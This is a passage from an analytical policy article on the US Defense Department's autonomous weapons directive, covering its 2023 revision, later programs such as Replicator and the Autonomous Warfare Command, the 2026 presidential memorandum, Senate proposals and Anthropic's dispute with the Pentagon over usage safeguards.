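Much of the other new material deals with practical problems in the review process. Under the old directive, Scharre writes, it was unclear how to start a review or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one. The new directive names the office that receives requests and includes a flow chart. It also sets up an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to advise the armed services and support the reviewers. The group's job is to "put the paper package together", as Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and it does not make decisions. Acquisition rules must now require programs to document why a weapon is exempt. Previously, Scharre notes, a weapon could pass through the acquisition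 system without anyone asking whether it needed senior review.

### Weapons that no longer need senior review

The 2023 directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels and select only materiel targets. For example, the exemption covers a gun on an uncrewed patrol boat that selects and shoots at incoming drones and missiles while an operator on shore watches and can stop it. Under the 2012 directive, the same weapon needed senior review because the boat had no crew.

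The boat's exemption is broader than the one for a crewed ship. A gun on a crewed ship is still exempt only against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but Scharre points out that the clause on uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. The boat's gun would therefore be exempt even if it fired at slow targets that an operator had ten minutes to consider. That seems backwards, because the boat has no crew, and the best argument for letting a machine fire without waiting for approval is that the crew may die if it waits.

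Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". He said almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. For example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon and fight a tank formation it happened to wander near. The limit to materiel targets protects people less than it seems to, since tanks have people inside and Scharre's examples of permitted targets include aircraft and vehicles. Supervision is the more serious limit, because an operator must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable.

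The revision also weakens the conditions of the exemption for weapons that defend crewed ships and bases. The exemption now covers "networked defense", in which the weapon may be far from what it protects. Under the old rule, Scharre explains, people near the weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. *Breaking Defense* infers that if the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error. A supervised weapon's design must let operators intervene, but the directive has no specific rule for what the weapon should do when a broken link prevents them from intervening.

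### Lost communications and the waiver

In one such case, the 2012 directive did have a rule. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing their own targets when communications failed. The 2023 directive drops that rule, but some of its effect survives because a semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to choose its own targets once its communications are jammed therefore still needs review, unless another exemption applies.

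But a drone may also start choosing targets because of a fault. The old rule required a design that prevented this. The new directive deals with it only through general duties to minimize failures and to break off an engagement that the weapon cannot complete as its commander intended. It still lists degraded communications as a cause of failure. Omitting the specific design requirement is odd, because Horowitz attributes the revision partly to the jamming in Ukraine.

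The waiver for urgent need is also easier to obtain. In 2012 the three reviewing officials could together request one from the Deputy Secretary. The revision replaced "and" with "or", as Scharre notes, so any one of them can now request it. The 2012 clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The new clause drops that exception, and the requirements that can be waived include the reviewers' duty to verify that the legal review has been done.

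A waiver can remove the review by senior officials, who would otherwise have to confirm that the legal review and testing had been done. The Pentagon must still do both. The waiver does not extend to the general testing requirements or to a separate paragraph that requires the armed services to have lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to acquire or modify.

### Reactions

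Defenders and critics of the revision largely agree that it makes autonomous weapons easier to approve. Scharre welcomed it for "putting in place the mechanics" of a review that had existed mostly on paper. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", since they would know which requirements they had to meet. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, defends it as clearer but little changed in substance.

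Horowitz argues that the review is not very burdensome, because it collects requirements that any weapon should meet, and that it prompts leaders to take an extra look at weapons that might cause concern. That extra scrutiny is a good reason to have a review, but it also makes it regrettable that the uncrewed boat no longer gets one. By his own account, the revision did not end the confusion, and he was still trying to correct it in 2025.

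Human Rights Watch called the revision inadequate. It wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows officials to approve both kinds. By February 2023, more than 70 countries supported a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions, so American policy conflicted with the position of many governments in a way that clearer drafting could not have resolved.

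Some of Human Rights Watch's objections to the wording are weaker. It worried that the new definition of an "unintended engagement" covers force against the wrong target but not unintended harm to civilians nearby. However, it quoted only part of the definition, which in both versions also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. It also objected that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control", including a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. But the new directive still requires protection against outsiders who interfere with a weapon, and a semi-autonomous weapon must still leave the operator in "control" of the decision to select targets.

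Human Rights Watch was right that some of the language is softer. Tests once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and now they must provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording is at least more accurate, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who adapts. More importantly, the directive now defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but gives no figures.

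### What the public knows about reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. Since the revision, officials have declined to say whether any has. Five days after Hicks approved the directive, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons, even when they asked about reviews under the old version.

The fullest public account is DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). That August, an unnamed senior Pentagon expert told its reporter, "We have started that process", but said he was unsure how much he could discuss because it was "not unclassified". This suggests that at least one weapon had entered the new process, but it doesn't show which one or whether the officials approved it. A spokesperson again refused to comment on particular systems and gave no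 reason. Kahn had praised the revision for establishing transparent governance, but the Pentagon became less open on this subject than it had been in 2019.

In a law for fiscal year 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to submit annual reports through 2029 listing the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, refused, exempted by waiver or still have under review, according to DefenseScoop (2024) and the Congressional Research Service. The first report was due by the end of 2025. The reports may have a classified annex, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the law, so the public may never see the lists. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing such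 weapons.

### Carter's text and Carter's pledge

The 2023 revision keeps the standard on human judgment and the two-stage review from the directive Carter signed, but it exempts some weapons from that review and drops his rule on lost communications.

It is harder to show that the 2023 revision departs from Carter's public pledge. If he meant that a person would approve each strike, his own directive and the revision fall short in the same way. If he meant that a person would set limits within which the machine works, as he later explained, the revision is closer to the pledge than his directive was, because it requires limits on area as well as time. It also puts in writing his idea that people remain responsible for what the machine does, at least where the weapon uses AI. But neither Carter nor Hicks wrote "never" into the policy, and three officials can still approve a weapon that chooses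 which people to kill.

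## US autonomous weapons programs and rules since 2023

Seven months after she approved the 2023 directive, Hicks announced a plan to buy thousands of autonomous systems. She and later officials have used the word "autonomous" loosely. A drone that takes off, follows a route and lands without a pilot is autonomous in the everyday sense, but it is an autonomous weapon system only if it can also select and engage targets by itself. Carter's pledge concerned the use of force, so ten thousand self-flying aircraft would not break it under any interpretation if people chose all the targets.

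### Replicator and the Air Force's uncrewed jets

Hicks announced the Replicator program on 28 August 2023 to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. She promised several thousand cheap, expendable systems within two years. The Pentagon put about $500 million into the program in fiscal year 2024 and requested about the same for 2025. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds of systems.

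The first purchase the Pentagon announced under Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition. Its operator picks the target on a video feed and can call off the attack, so it is semi-autonomous in normal use. Replicator also paid for software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of uncrewed vehicles at once, and it is much less clear what the operator decides with that many vehicles. Hicks said in November 2023 that a human being is always responsible for the use of force. Her statement repeats the part of Carter's pledge about accountability but doesn't specify who picks the targets.

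The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and carry missiles or sensors. Frank Kendall, who in 2016 had asked what the United States might lose through restraint, ran the Air Force from 2021 to 2025 and used a planning figure of 1,000 aircraft, each costing a quarter to a third as much as an F-35. Two competing designs, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in 2025. Anduril's jet followed its mission plan while an operator watched and nobody controlled it by stick and throttle, but the flight provides no evidence about target selection.

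In May 2024, after riding in an F-16 flown by software, Kendall told the Associated Press that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons. He added that people would always oversee the weapons' use.

If a fighter pilot orders one of these jets to shoot down a particular bomber, the jet is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon, no matter how much of the flying and aiming it does. If the pilot tells the same jet to clear a stretch of sky and it selects which enemy aircraft to attack, it is acting as an autonomous weapon, and it would need senior review because it is being used offensively.

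### From a small group to a new command

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body within US Special Operations Command. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, up from about $225 million the year before. In January 2026 the group helped launch a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for a drone swarm. Depending on the order, such software could fall on either side of the directive's line. A commander who orders the swarm to destroy one missile battery that scouts have found has chosen the target, but one who orders it to stop vehicles crossing a river leaves much of that choice to the swarm.

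Pete Hegseth, Secretary of Defense since January 2025, reorganized these programs twice in one year. He first created a manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems" who reports directly to the department's top leadership, according to Williams (2026) in *Under new management*. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts as the military's twelfth combatant command. Each service will set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

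The command is supposed to link procurement with combat operations. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an interim team, Project Agincourt, that will move money and decisions closer to combat units and connect front-line operators with engineers and companies so that they can change equipment quickly. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for an adaptable system, more than for any one type of drone.

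So far the results are mostly deadlines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a one-page memo of 30 November calls for initial operation by 1 October 2027 and for the Pentagon to propose a four-star commander to the president by 7 January. The mission statement in the memo includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than whatever the enemy loses or spends to stop them. Despite the command's name, the quoted mission is about uncrewed equipment and its price. It does not address who selects targets or authorizes force, so the directive still governs those questions.

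If the plan to adapt quickly leads a team to rewrite an approved weapon's software every few weeks, someone will have to decide each time whether the change is large enough for the directive to require a new senior review.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. It also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the subject.

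Trump specified very little about the new text. It must keep up with fast-changing AI, "respect the chain of command", and fit the memorandum's general policy of speeding up adoption and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. That policy also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". For a missile that nobody can recall after launch, this could be a stricter test than the directive's. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. Trump criticizes rival countries for neglecting "appropriate human oversight" but sets no minimum level of oversight for American forces.

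The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command. The memorandum broadly supports that reading, but the clause that makes commanders "responsible and accountable" covers only their duties on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not mention strikes.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was worried about the haste. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (DefenseScoop, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the previous rewrite, was less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusted the military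 to insist on reliable weapons and that the text was built to adapt to new technology.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This repeats an old misreading of the directive, even though the Pentagon wrote the policy. The official also said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", which is much closer to Carter's view.

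The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security on 24 July, treated the update as still pending. DefenseScoop's reports on the new command, the latest from 2 December, do not mention a new text. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest public version.

### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive in 90 days, which makes it weak protection. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed firmer rules in its draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June, five days after Trump signed his memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the rules' language to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into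 the draft.

The committee would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. It still does not define "appropriate", but it lists features that a system must have:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end the operation;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

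If the final law applied the first of these to every autonomous weapon, it would go further than either directive, because both let officials approve a weapon that no one can call back. A Harpy-like munition without a radio link would have trouble meeting the Senate's requirements. The requirement for records also revives Carter's early demand that decisions be traceable.

Other provisions would create a repository of failures and near misses and prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. In the same year's budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

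The committee still supports autonomous weapons. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems three months before Hegseth announced his. The senators evidently think, as Carter did, that the Pentagon can field more of these weapons while adding rules for their use.

The bill was still pending in the autumn. The Arms Control Association describes a sparer House version and uncertain prospects for the Senate's language. The legal research group LawAI said negotiations were under way, and Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, reported on 26 October that Congress was considering at least some safeguards. The bill had probably not become law by 30 November. The Project Agincourt memo of that date, the latest evidence available, still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not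 pass legislation for the new command, in which case Hegseth could delegate the authorities he already has.

### Anthropic and the supplier's veto

Carter had expected the buyer to insist on ethics and the engineers to resist. In 2026 the roles were reversed.

In January Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

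Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

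Neither ruling settles how much human judgment a weapon needs, because the dispute was over who may set the limit. Trump's memorandum sets out the government's position for every supplier. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, restrict its use, or alter it materially without approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed.

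There is a reasonable argument for denying suppliers a veto over lawful military uses. A supplier should not be able to switch something off in the middle of a battle without the commander knowing beforehand, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But "lawful" is a loose limit, because American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Without the supplier's veto, the remaining restraints are the law of war and a directive that the Pentagon may rewrite or waive. A treaty is unlikely to add another restraint soon. At UN talks in November 2026, the United States, Russia and Israel were set to oppose binding rules, and Washington proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

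### Counter-drone weapons and what is in service

Hegseth has also tried to speed up the purchase of weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported his guidance on 2 October, and a corrected copy followed in November. The guidance targets the long approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Buying faster does not in itself change who selects a target or who must sign for an autonomous weapon. It would also seldom conflict with the requirement for senior review, because supervised base defenses against drone swarms were already exempt.

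The United States has openly had defensive weapons that pick their own targets since the Phalanx. The clearest offensive example is a version of the Tomahawk missile that Scharre describes in *Army of None*. The Navy deployed it in the 1980s to fly over the horizon, search for Soviet ships and attack what it found, then withdrew it in the 1990s without having fired it in combat.

Nothing comparable is on the public record since Carter signed his directive, but that record may be incomplete because the Pentagon is silent about senior reviews. Tan notes that some weapons are technically able to run fully autonomously, and only policy keeps them semi-autonomous in the field. If their makers intended them to run fully autonomously, the weapons should have gone to senior review, unless another exemption applied. They may not have needed review if the ability is a by-product of good software, but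 outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

Press accounts can make autonomous weapons seem newer than they are. NPR reports warnings that weapons able to choose targets and kill by themselves are months away, and says that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. By the Pentagon's definition, the Harpy was already an autonomous weapon decades ago. The new development would be far more of these weapons, able to attack a much wider range of targets.

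### Whether the programs fit Carter's position

Carter, who funded swarming drones and thought good engineering could combine performance with ethics, would have recognized much of this. Most of the known spending is on uncrewed movement, coordination and cheaper production. As far as outsiders can tell, the judgment standard and the two-stage review still apply to any of these systems that begins to select targets. If a commander sets tight limits for a swarm and answers for the result, that is the arrangement Carter described to Ian Bremmer using the example of a guided missile.

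The case against starts from the same example, because a person who fires one missile can think about one target. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. At that rate, a force could have a person approve every target and still exercise little of the judgment that the directive is meant to protect. Many people presumably shared the work, though, so the figure does not measure how long anyone spent on a given strike.

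Early in that war, American forces struck a girls' school that they had labeled as a military facility, reportedly because their data was out of date. NOTUS does not say that AI chose the school. But outdated data was on Carter's list of things an audit should catch, and the strike closely resembled the one he had imagined having to explain at a press conference.

Software that recommends targets may also fall outside the directive. If a person approves each recommendation and then fires an ordinary missile, the weapon is semi-autonomous or not autonomous at all, and no senior official has to review the software as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Reviews would then cover the stage where much of the deciding now happens, but reviewers would have far more to examine at a time when the Pentagon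 wants to field weapons faster and spend less on testing them.

The number of autonomous weapons weakens Carter's position more than their speed does. He had accepted that machines would act faster than people, and relied on audits and double checks before launch. Those controls take time and staff for every new weapon and every important change to its software, and a program can add drones far more easily than it can add testers.
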